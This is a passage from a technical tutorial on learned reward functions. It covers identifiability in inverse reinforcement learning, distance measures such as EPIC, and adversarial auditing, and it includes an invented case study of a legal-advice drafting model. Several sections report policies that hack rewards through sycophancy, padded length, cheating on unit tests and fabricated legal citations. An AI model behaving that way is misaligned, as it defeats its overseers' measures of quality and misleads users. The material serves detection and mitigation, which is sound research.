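For any β above zero, the two environments pass the rank test. But if β is 0.1, an expert in state 0 chooses action 0 about 48% of the time under the true reward and 52% under the negated one. Telling the two rewards apart with a 5% chance of error takes roughly 1,200 observed choices in that state, or about 130,000 if β is 0.01.

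In a third environment, state 1 is permanent and an agent in state 0 can choose to stay or to move there. A policy trained on the negated reward stays in state 0 about 96% of the time. Measured by the true objective, it loses 4.81 on average, out of roughly 16 for the best policy. (The printed definition of this environment has the agent choosing in state 1 instead, which would give a loss of only about 1.1. The figure of 4.81 fits the version described here.)

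Cao and colleagues had warned that their equations can be badly conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated policy produce large errors in the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour turned this warning into a measurement. Each environment has its own set of shaping terms that leave behaviour unchanged, and these sets form planes in the space of all rewards. The second-smallest angle between the two planes, θ, shows how different the environments are for this purpose. If each expert falls short of optimal by at most ε under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most proportional to

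ε / sin²(θ/2)

When the angle θ is small, halving it makes this bound four times as large. In a grid-world test of the idea, one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds increased the angle, and the learned reward then transferred better to a south wind and to a grid with rearranged controls.

The constant in the bound can be very large, and it grows as the expert becomes more predictable. An expert that always takes the best action shows which action is best, but not how much better it is than the others. With a single expert, the researchers could guarantee transfer only to environments similar to the original.

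### Choosing where to watch the expert

If differences between environments matter this much, a designer should choose carefully where to collect demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that picks the environment expected to reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

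They tested it on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each method 100 demonstrations, then measured its worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments. In one version of the test, the ten training environments were about equally different from each other. In the other, some were more alike than others. The table shows the losses multiplied by 100.

| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
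|---|---|---|
| Chosen environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| All ten environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

In this experiment, unlike in the ant test, the researchers trained new policies on GAIL's reward in the new environments. Those policies did worst in both columns. A reward from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning did better, but one learned from a single environment transferred slightly worse than copying the expert's actions. In these tests, learning a reward worked better than copying only when the demonstrations came from several environments.

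Sometimes the most useful environment is one in which the expert cannot succeed. From a set of 100 random mazes, the method often chose mazes with no path to any goal. An expert trapped in an open area wanders at random, which shows that none of the squares there is worth more than the others. With 20 demonstrations, the method did as well as cycling through all the mazes did with 100 demonstrations.

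Villin and colleagues also proved that the loss in a new environment has one part that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate and another that comes from aspects of the reward that none of the training environments reveals. More demonstrations in those environments can't reduce the second part. For example, no number of additional trips to the dock would show whether the robot at the junction should park there.

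The environments in these tests were small, and the simulated experts behaved exactly as the theory assumes. Rawat and Rust describe a large application in which Google Maps fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of its routes by 16–24%. Travellers in different cities face different road networks, so this data probably contains much of the variety that data from a single laboratory would lack.

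### What demonstrations can establish

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call a reward partially identifiable when even unlimited data only narrows it down to a set of possible rewards. They analysed this ambiguity for several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons of trajectories. Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is used for.

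Any reward in the set can be used to train a policy in the original environment, since all of them lead to the expert's behaviour. If the expert's choices are random in the assumed way, demonstrations from one environment also show how strongly it prefers each action there. Predicting what it would do after the environment changes requires either a further assumption, such as a state-only reward in a decomposable environment, or demonstrations from sufficiently different environments.

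A method can always return a single reward by adding a rule for choosing among those that fit the demonstrations. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, selects one by least squares and proves how accurately it can be estimated from a limited number of demonstrations. The guarantee applies to the selected reward, which may not be the one the expert was pursuing.

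Human comparisons of short clips can narrow the set of possible rewards further, because shaping usually changes the total rewards of two clips that end in different states. But this works only if raters judge what happens in the clip rather than what they expect to happen next. The contractors who favoured Atari clips in which the policy seemed to be heading somewhere promising were partly reporting the value of the final state. A reward model fitted to such labels learns a shaped reward that includes the raters' expectations about that game.

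Before reusing a reward, a designer can look for a second reward that fits the demonstrations about equally well, then train a policy on each in a simulation of the new environment. If the two policies behave differently, the demonstrations don't determine what to do there, and the designer needs to watch an expert in an environment where the two rewards predict different actions.

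## Testing a learned reward before relying on it

Training policies just to compare rewards takes a lot of compute, and tests that need less can rule out many bad rewards first. The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most compute. They are meant for a designer who has already checked whether a classifier can separate the two sources on data with no task behaviour, and who will run the constant-reward control wherever episodes vary in length.

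| Step | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inspect the reward function | Which features change the score | Whether a policy will exploit them |
| 2. Compare it with a known reward | How closely the two agree on chosen data | Anything about outcomes outside that data |
| 3. Search for exploits | That an exploit exists | That no exploit exists |
| 4. Train a fresh policy on the frozen reward | What behaviour the reward produces in one environment | What it produces elsewhere or in a longer run |
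| 5. Monitor the real training run | When reward and quality separate | Faults that the independent measure also misses |

### Saliency maps and counterfactual inputs

A saliency map shows how much the reward changes when each part of the input changes slightly. For an image, a program can compute the slope of the reward with respect to every pixel, or blur one patch at a time and record the effect. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used such maps to form hypotheses about a reward. They then tested the hypotheses with counterfactual inputs, which are hand-edited examples that may never occur naturally.

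One of their rewards came from a small grid world with a goal block in one of two corners. The true reward was 1 for moving onto the block and 0 otherwise. A network learned to predict it from a picture before each move and a picture after. The saliency map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second picture. That was odd, because an agent standing on the block hides it, so only the first picture shows where the block was.

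Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network gave a reward of 1 whenever no goal block was visible. When they erased the block, the reward was close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second block and put the agent on the first, the reward was close to 0. With many blocks, the reward was strongly negative.

A policy trained on this reward nonetheless did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even in a new environment with two goals. The rewards there were numerically wrong, but reaching a goal still gave the highest reward. The reward would fail badly if the environment contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, because the policy would head for that object.

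In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a reward network relied on the score display. Removing the display made its predictions much noisier, but a policy trained on them scored 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. Saliency maps treat every change in the reward as equally important, even though doubling all rewards has no effect on the best policy and swapping the top two outcomes can change it completely. Michaud and colleagues warn that these methods can also miss problems and give "a false sense of security".

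To avoid having to interpret a network, some researchers learn the reward as a decision tree, which people can read directly. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) notes that readable forms of reward can perform worse.

Counterfactual inputs are easy to make for a text discriminator. A tester can take a reference answer, change a correct number to a wrong one, and compare the drop in score with the drop from removing a heading. If removing the heading lowers the score more, the tester should look for well-formatted answers with wrong numbers in the later steps.

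### Scoring every one-word answer

A language model has a finite vocabulary, so a program can score every possible one-token answer to a question. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for ten open preference reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. Their question asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, and they scored about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens as answers, depending on the model.

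Two reward models from the same developer gave very different rankings. One ranked variants of "love" and "wonder" highest and slurs and violent words lowest. The other ranked "freedom" highest, and code fragments made up most of its lowest-ranked items. Both gave very low scores to some words for groups of people, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appeared mostly in responses that raters had rejected as unsafe. A policy trained on these rewards might avoid mentioning the groups.

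They also compared the models with visitors to a website who had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of people, things and concepts. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.29, so a reward model and the visitors put about 65% of pairs in the same order. Two reward models agreed on about 78%. Out of roughly 7,500 items, the visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The visitors saw pictures and weren't a representative sample, which could explain some of the disagreement but probably not a gap that large.

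Two tokens already allow at least 16 billion combinations, so Christian and colleagues used a guided search for longer answers instead of an exhaustive one. For one model, the word "LIFE" with some formatting marks scored about twice as high as the best single token. A one-word ranking can therefore reveal crude biases, but not how the reward model scores a paragraph.

### Reconstructing a reward from the trained policy

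A tester can also infer a reward from a policy already trained on it. If the policy maximizes the reward minus a KL penalty, the log ratio of the trained model's probability for a response to the starting model's gives the reward, up to its scale and a constant for each prompt.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, estimate this ratio with a network that has to pick out the trained model's response from a set that also contains four of the starting model's. In effect, it is a discriminator whose reference examples come from the trained model. They then use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The reward becomes

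reward = constant + sum of (feature's strength × feature's fixed weight)

To find the features behind an exploit, the method takes responses already known to exploit the reward and flags any feature whose contribution to the reward on them is at least two standard deviations above normal. For a reward that favoured long answers, it flagged 22 features, covering needless elaboration, restatement, caveats and padded lists. For one that encouraged excessive caution, it flagged 19, covering refusals, hedging and safety phrases.

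The reconstruction was fairly accurate in tests with five known reward models, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89. The flagged features separated exploits from other responses with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward. (AUC is the probability that a random exploit gets a higher suspicion score than a random ordinary response, so 0.5 is guessing.)

The method needs about 100 to 500 labelled exploits, so someone must already know what the exploit looks like. It also needs a finished policy, and an exploit that this policy never found does not affect the ratio. The method is therefore better suited to explaining a known failure than to approving a new reward.

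### Measuring the distance to a known reward

Subtracting one reward from another is a poor way to compare them, because shaping and scaling can change every number without changing the best policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, removed both effects with a measure called EPIC. For a move from state s to state s' by action a, EPIC corrects the reward as follows:

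1. Start with the reward for the move.
2. Add γ times the average reward for moves out of s'.
3. Subtract the average reward for moves out of s.
4. Subtract γ times the average reward over all moves.

In symbols, with capital letters for randomly drawn states and actions:

C(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γE[R(s', A, S')] − E[R(s, A, S')] − γE[R(S, A, S')]

Shaping cancels out. Raising the potential of s by 1 lowers the reward for the move by 1, but it also lowers the average that step 3 subtracts. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over a chosen set of moves, called the coverage distribution:

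distance = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

A distance of 0 means the corrected rewards differ only in scale, 0.71 means they are uncorrelated, and 1 means they are exact opposites.

The robot at the junction makes a convenient example. Its fixed learned reward still pays 0.9 for turning left and −0.9 for turning right after the dock and the puddle swap places. With γ = 0.9 and all states and actions equally likely in the averages, the corrected rewards are:

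| Move | True reward | Fixed learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left to the dock | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Right to the puddle | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Back to the junction | 0 | 0 |
| Left to the puddle, after the swap | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Right to the dock, after the swap | 0.9 | −0.9 |

For the first row, the true reward for leaving the junction is 0, and step 2 adds 0.9 times the reward of 1 for leaving the dock. The last two steps subtract nothing, because both averages are 0.

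Whether the test finds the fault depends on the data the tester chooses. If the coverage includes only the original layout, the distance is 0 and the faulty reward looks perfect. If half of the moves come from the swapped layout, the distance is 0.71.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on the maze from the AIRL experiments. They also built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except that it gives an even larger reward at a spot that random policies and experts rarely visit. The table gives the distance from the true reward, with coverage from a random policy.

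| Reward | EPIC distance | Score of a fresh policy | Score of the policy trained alongside the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | |
| Learned from true reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 | |
| Learned from preference comparisons | 0.07 | −5.6 | |
| State-only AIRL | 0.57 | −27.3 | −5.4 |
| AIRL with states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −5.1 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | −30.4 | |

The distance predicted a fresh policy's score well for the four learned rewards, but Mirage looked almost perfect by this measure and produced a terrible policy. Mirage's distance rose to 0.40 when the coverage mixed random and expert behaviour. Gleave and colleagues recommend coverage that includes all plausible moves. They also prove that a small distance limits how much true reward a policy can lose, even in a new environment. But the limit grows with K, which measures how much more often the best policies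 make some move than the coverage does. With 20 states, 5 actions and uniform coverage, K could be as high as 2,000, so the guarantee may be too loose to use.

*STARC* (2023), a later framework for comparing rewards, points out that EPIC samples the current and next states independently. EPIC's averages can therefore include physically impossible transitions, where a learned reward's output is pure extrapolation.

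The main obstacle to testing a learned reward is that people learn one when they have no true reward to compare it with. A tester can instead run the whole method on a similar task with a known reward, or compare the learned reward with careful human grades on a small sample. For a language model that receives one score per response, the tester only needs to remove a constant per prompt, by subtracting each prompt's average from both the rewards and the grades before correlating them. Gleave and colleagues also suggest grouping similar rewards learned by different methods and trusting large groups more, but models trained on the same comparisons can agree because they share errors.

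### Training one model to find exploits and another to recognise them

Fixed test data rarely contains the outputs that a policy will find under pressure, so the third step is a deliberate search. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train two models against a frozen preference reward model. The Hacker, a language model, maximises

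reward + 0.5 · log(Auditor's score) − KL penalty

The Auditor is a small network that takes the reward model's internal activity, rather than the text, as input and estimates the probability that a response is genuinely good. It trains on preferred responses from the original data as positives and suspicious Hacker responses as negatives. A response is suspicious if it earns a higher reward than the preferred response while the reward model's internal activity moves in a direction unlike the usual step from a rejected response to a preferred one.

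After a warm-up, the Auditor trains only when it is failing to detect the Hacker's exploits, and this training includes old exploits that it had missed. Once both have trained, a new policy learns from the reward multiplied by a power of the Auditor's score.

The tests covered sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), excessive length and cheating on unit tests. For 500 good responses and 500 exploits that all had high rewards, the average scores were:

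| Judge | Good responses | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The good responses came from the preference data and the exploits from the Hacker, so the Auditor may have relied partly on recognising where each response came from. A fairer test would compare good and bad responses from the same policy. Other evidence suggests that the Auditor did learn something useful. With ordinary training, a Llama-3.1-8B policy gave sycophantic answers 67.6% of the time and cheated 56.9% of the time. Using the Auditor lowered these rates to 36.4% and 18.4%, and the policy also solved slightly more programming problems. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses, without an Auditor, lowered them only to 43.1% and 32.3%.

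Detection carried over only to similar exploits. An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected excessive length with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.77, and one trained on excessive length detected sycophancy about as well. Auditors scored roughly 0.8 on the kind of exploit they had trained on. When either the training or the evaluation involved cheating on unit tests, the AUC fell to between 0.55 and 0.62, not much better than guessing. The exploits themselves carried over more easily. A Hacker trained only to cheat on unit tests was sycophantic 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2%.

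When an Auditor finds nothing suspicious, that is therefore only weak evidence against a new kind of exploit. The KL penalty also keeps the Hacker close to fluent text, so it would probably never find the high-scoring gibberish that an unrestricted attack can. A useful test has people read the highest-scoring outputs, and its report gives the number of search steps and the strength of any penalty.

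### Training a fresh policy on the frozen reward

A policy's performance is poor evidence about the reward it trained alongside. Both AIRL policies in the maze came close to the best possible score, but new policies trained on the finished rewards failed. This happened even with the state-only reward, which Fu and colleagues had reported transferred to a rearranged maze.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether rewards learned from preference comparisons could train new policies. They froze each reward, trained a new policy on it from random weights and scored that policy on the true objective. On a simulated two-legged runner, they varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons but kept the total number of comparisons the same. When the original policy trained longer between rounds, it performed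 better, but the new policy trained on the frozen reward performed worse.

Their explanation is that a strong original policy produces mostly good behaviour to compare, so the reward model has little data on the clumsy behaviour a fresh policy starts with and guides it poorly early on. They didn't find the same pattern in small grid worlds.

In one of those grid worlds, fresh policies trained on a single reward model were erratic, and many earned almost nothing. When trained on the average of five reward models, every fresh policy did at least as well as the original. The original policies had performed about equally well in both cases, so the difference showed up only after retraining.

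The length of the test matters too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) retrained policies on corrected rewards in simulations of traffic control, blood glucose management and a pandemic. The new policies were nearly optimal, but performance in the glucose task deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the correction. The paper recommends training for the same number of steps as during the correction. A tester should also continue training past the planned length to find out how close the planned stopping point is to failure.

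Reinforcement learning can fail even with a good reward, so a bad result doesn't always mean the reward is bad. If the fresh policy earns less learned reward than the original policy, its training probably failed. If it earns as much or more but behaves worse, the reward is flawed.

A good result can also be misleading. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a reward that ranks A first but C above B. A policy goes to A under either ranking, so the mistake appears only when A becomes unavailable. Anyone who plans to change the environment therefore also needs a transfer test.

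For language models, a fresh policy normally starts from the same pretrained model as the planned run, with a new random seed. If the discriminator will keep training during use, the test should repeat the whole co-training procedure, because a failure of the frozen final discriminator may not matter in that case.

The people or models that judge the result should not have helped train the reward or choose which version of the policy to keep. They shouldn't know which system wrote which answer, and they need enough information to catch errors that the original raters may have missed. Several judges are better than one, since the measured advantage of a method such as Generative Adversarial Distillation can depend heavily on the judge. With 200 comparisons, the margin of error on a 50% result is about seven percentage points.

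### Warning signs during training

The gap between the reward and an independent measure of quality is the most useful thing to monitor. Beigi and colleagues plotted both for their three kinds of exploit. In their runs, quality on the length task peaked early and then declined while the reward kept rising. Cheating on unit tests caused the earliest and sharpest divergence, and quality fell below the starting model's. With sycophancy, reward and quality rose together for a long time before separating, so a team that stopped checking after a healthy start would have missed the problem.

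Output length is easy to track and often changes early. Longer output isn't necessarily bad, but if length rises, judges should also compare answers of similar length, so that extra words can't account for the whole improvement.

A search for repeated text is not enough to test diversity, because it would have missed the many differently worded abstracts about oysters. *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks* (2018) describes a better check. The tester mixes equal numbers of reference examples and generated outputs, then counts how often an item's nearest neighbour comes from its own set. If the two distributions match, this happens about half the time for both sets. If the generator produces only a few kinds of output, most generated items have a generated nearest neighbour, but so do many reference examples. The own-set rates might then be 80% for generated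 items and 20% for reference examples. These average to 50%, just as they would if the distributions matched, so the tester has to look at the two rates separately. An average well below 50% suggests that the generator is copying reference examples, because each copy sits right next to its original.

### Reading a discriminator's accuracy

A discriminator's accuracy can be near 50% because the policy matches the reference, because the discriminator has trained too little, or because its design or inputs prevent it from detecting a remaining difference.

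A newly trained discriminator can help test a learned reward. The test works like the earlier check for irrelevant differences, but the tester uses new policy outputs and an equal number of reference examples not used in training. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) set out the statistics in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, and *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) describes the same procedure for image generators.

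The new classifier was never trained against older policies, and nobody pauses its training to keep it from getting too strong. A tester can train one classifier with the original design and another that is larger or receives more inputs.

| Original discriminator | New one, same design | New one, larger or with more inputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 50% | Near 50% | Near 50% | A good match, or a blind spot common to all three |
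| Near 50% | Well above 50% | Well above 50% | The original discriminator trained too little |
| Near 50% | Near 50% | Well above 50% | The original design has a blind spot |

How close to 50% a classifier's accuracy must be to count as guessing depends on the size of the test set. If the distributions match, accuracy on n test items varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 items. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a classifier whose real accuracy is 52% would pass as guessing about 65% of the time with 1,000 items, but only 12% of the time with 5,000.

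Rare differences are much harder to find. If an expert makes a mistake in 1% of attempts and the policy in 0.1%, even the best possible discriminator is right only 50.45% of the time. A tester would need about 76,000 test items to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Accuracy can't rule out rare but serious errors, so testers have to look for those directly.

High accuracy doesn't prove failure either. Lopez-Paz and Oquab found that a classifier working from raw pixels recognised generated images almost perfectly, regardless of how good they looked. They suggest examining the items the classifier identifies most confidently, because these show where the real and generated distributions differ. A person can then decide whether the difference matters.

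### An invented case from first test to decision

In this invented example, a housing charity wants a language model to draft replies to tenants' legal questions. It has 6,000 replies written by its own advisers. It trains a discriminator to distinguish these from the model's drafts, and plans to freeze the discriminator and use its logit as the reward for 1,000 updates.

The team inspects the reward by editing 200 adviser replies. Deleting a reference to a law lowers the logit by 1.8 on average. Changing a deadline from 14 days to 40, which makes the advice wrong, lowers it by only 0.1.

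Advisers grade eight drafts for each of 300 questions against a checklist. After the team subtracts each question's average, the correlation between rewards and grades is 0.6, which corresponds to a distance of 0.45. Among the quarter of drafts with the highest rewards, the correlation is only 0.1, a distance of 0.67. Some of this drop is inevitable, because looking only at high scores weakens almost any correlation. The low correlation still matters because training will favour these drafts.

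**Search.** The team trains a copy of the model on the frozen reward with a weak KL penalty. Of the copy's 50 highest-scoring drafts, 31 cite a law that doesn't exist.

The charity rejects this reward. It gives the discriminator the text of the relevant law and adds adviser replies with altered deadlines to the negative examples. It also writes a program that looks up every citation and subtracts a large penalty for a false one. After retraining, a wrong deadline lowers the logit by 1.5, and a search of the same length finds serious errors in 2 of the top 50 drafts.

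The team trains three new policies for 2,000 updates, twice the planned length. Two advisers who wrote none of the reference replies compare 200 drafts with the starting model's, without knowing which model wrote each one. They prefer the new drafts 62% of the time after 1,000 updates but only 51% after 2,000, although the reward is still rising. The average draft grows from 240 words to 290 after 1,000 updates and 430 after 2,000.

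A new discriminator recognises the drafts from update 1,000 with 73% accuracy. When the team compares only replies of similar length, its accuracy falls to 56%, so length accounts for most of the remaining difference.

The charity decides to use the reward for 1,000 updates, and only for the kinds of question it tested. An adviser checks every draft before it goes out. The team grades 100 drafts every 100 updates and stops training if the grades fall twice in a row or the average length passes 320 words. If the law changes, the charity collects new replies and repeats the tests before training on the reward again.
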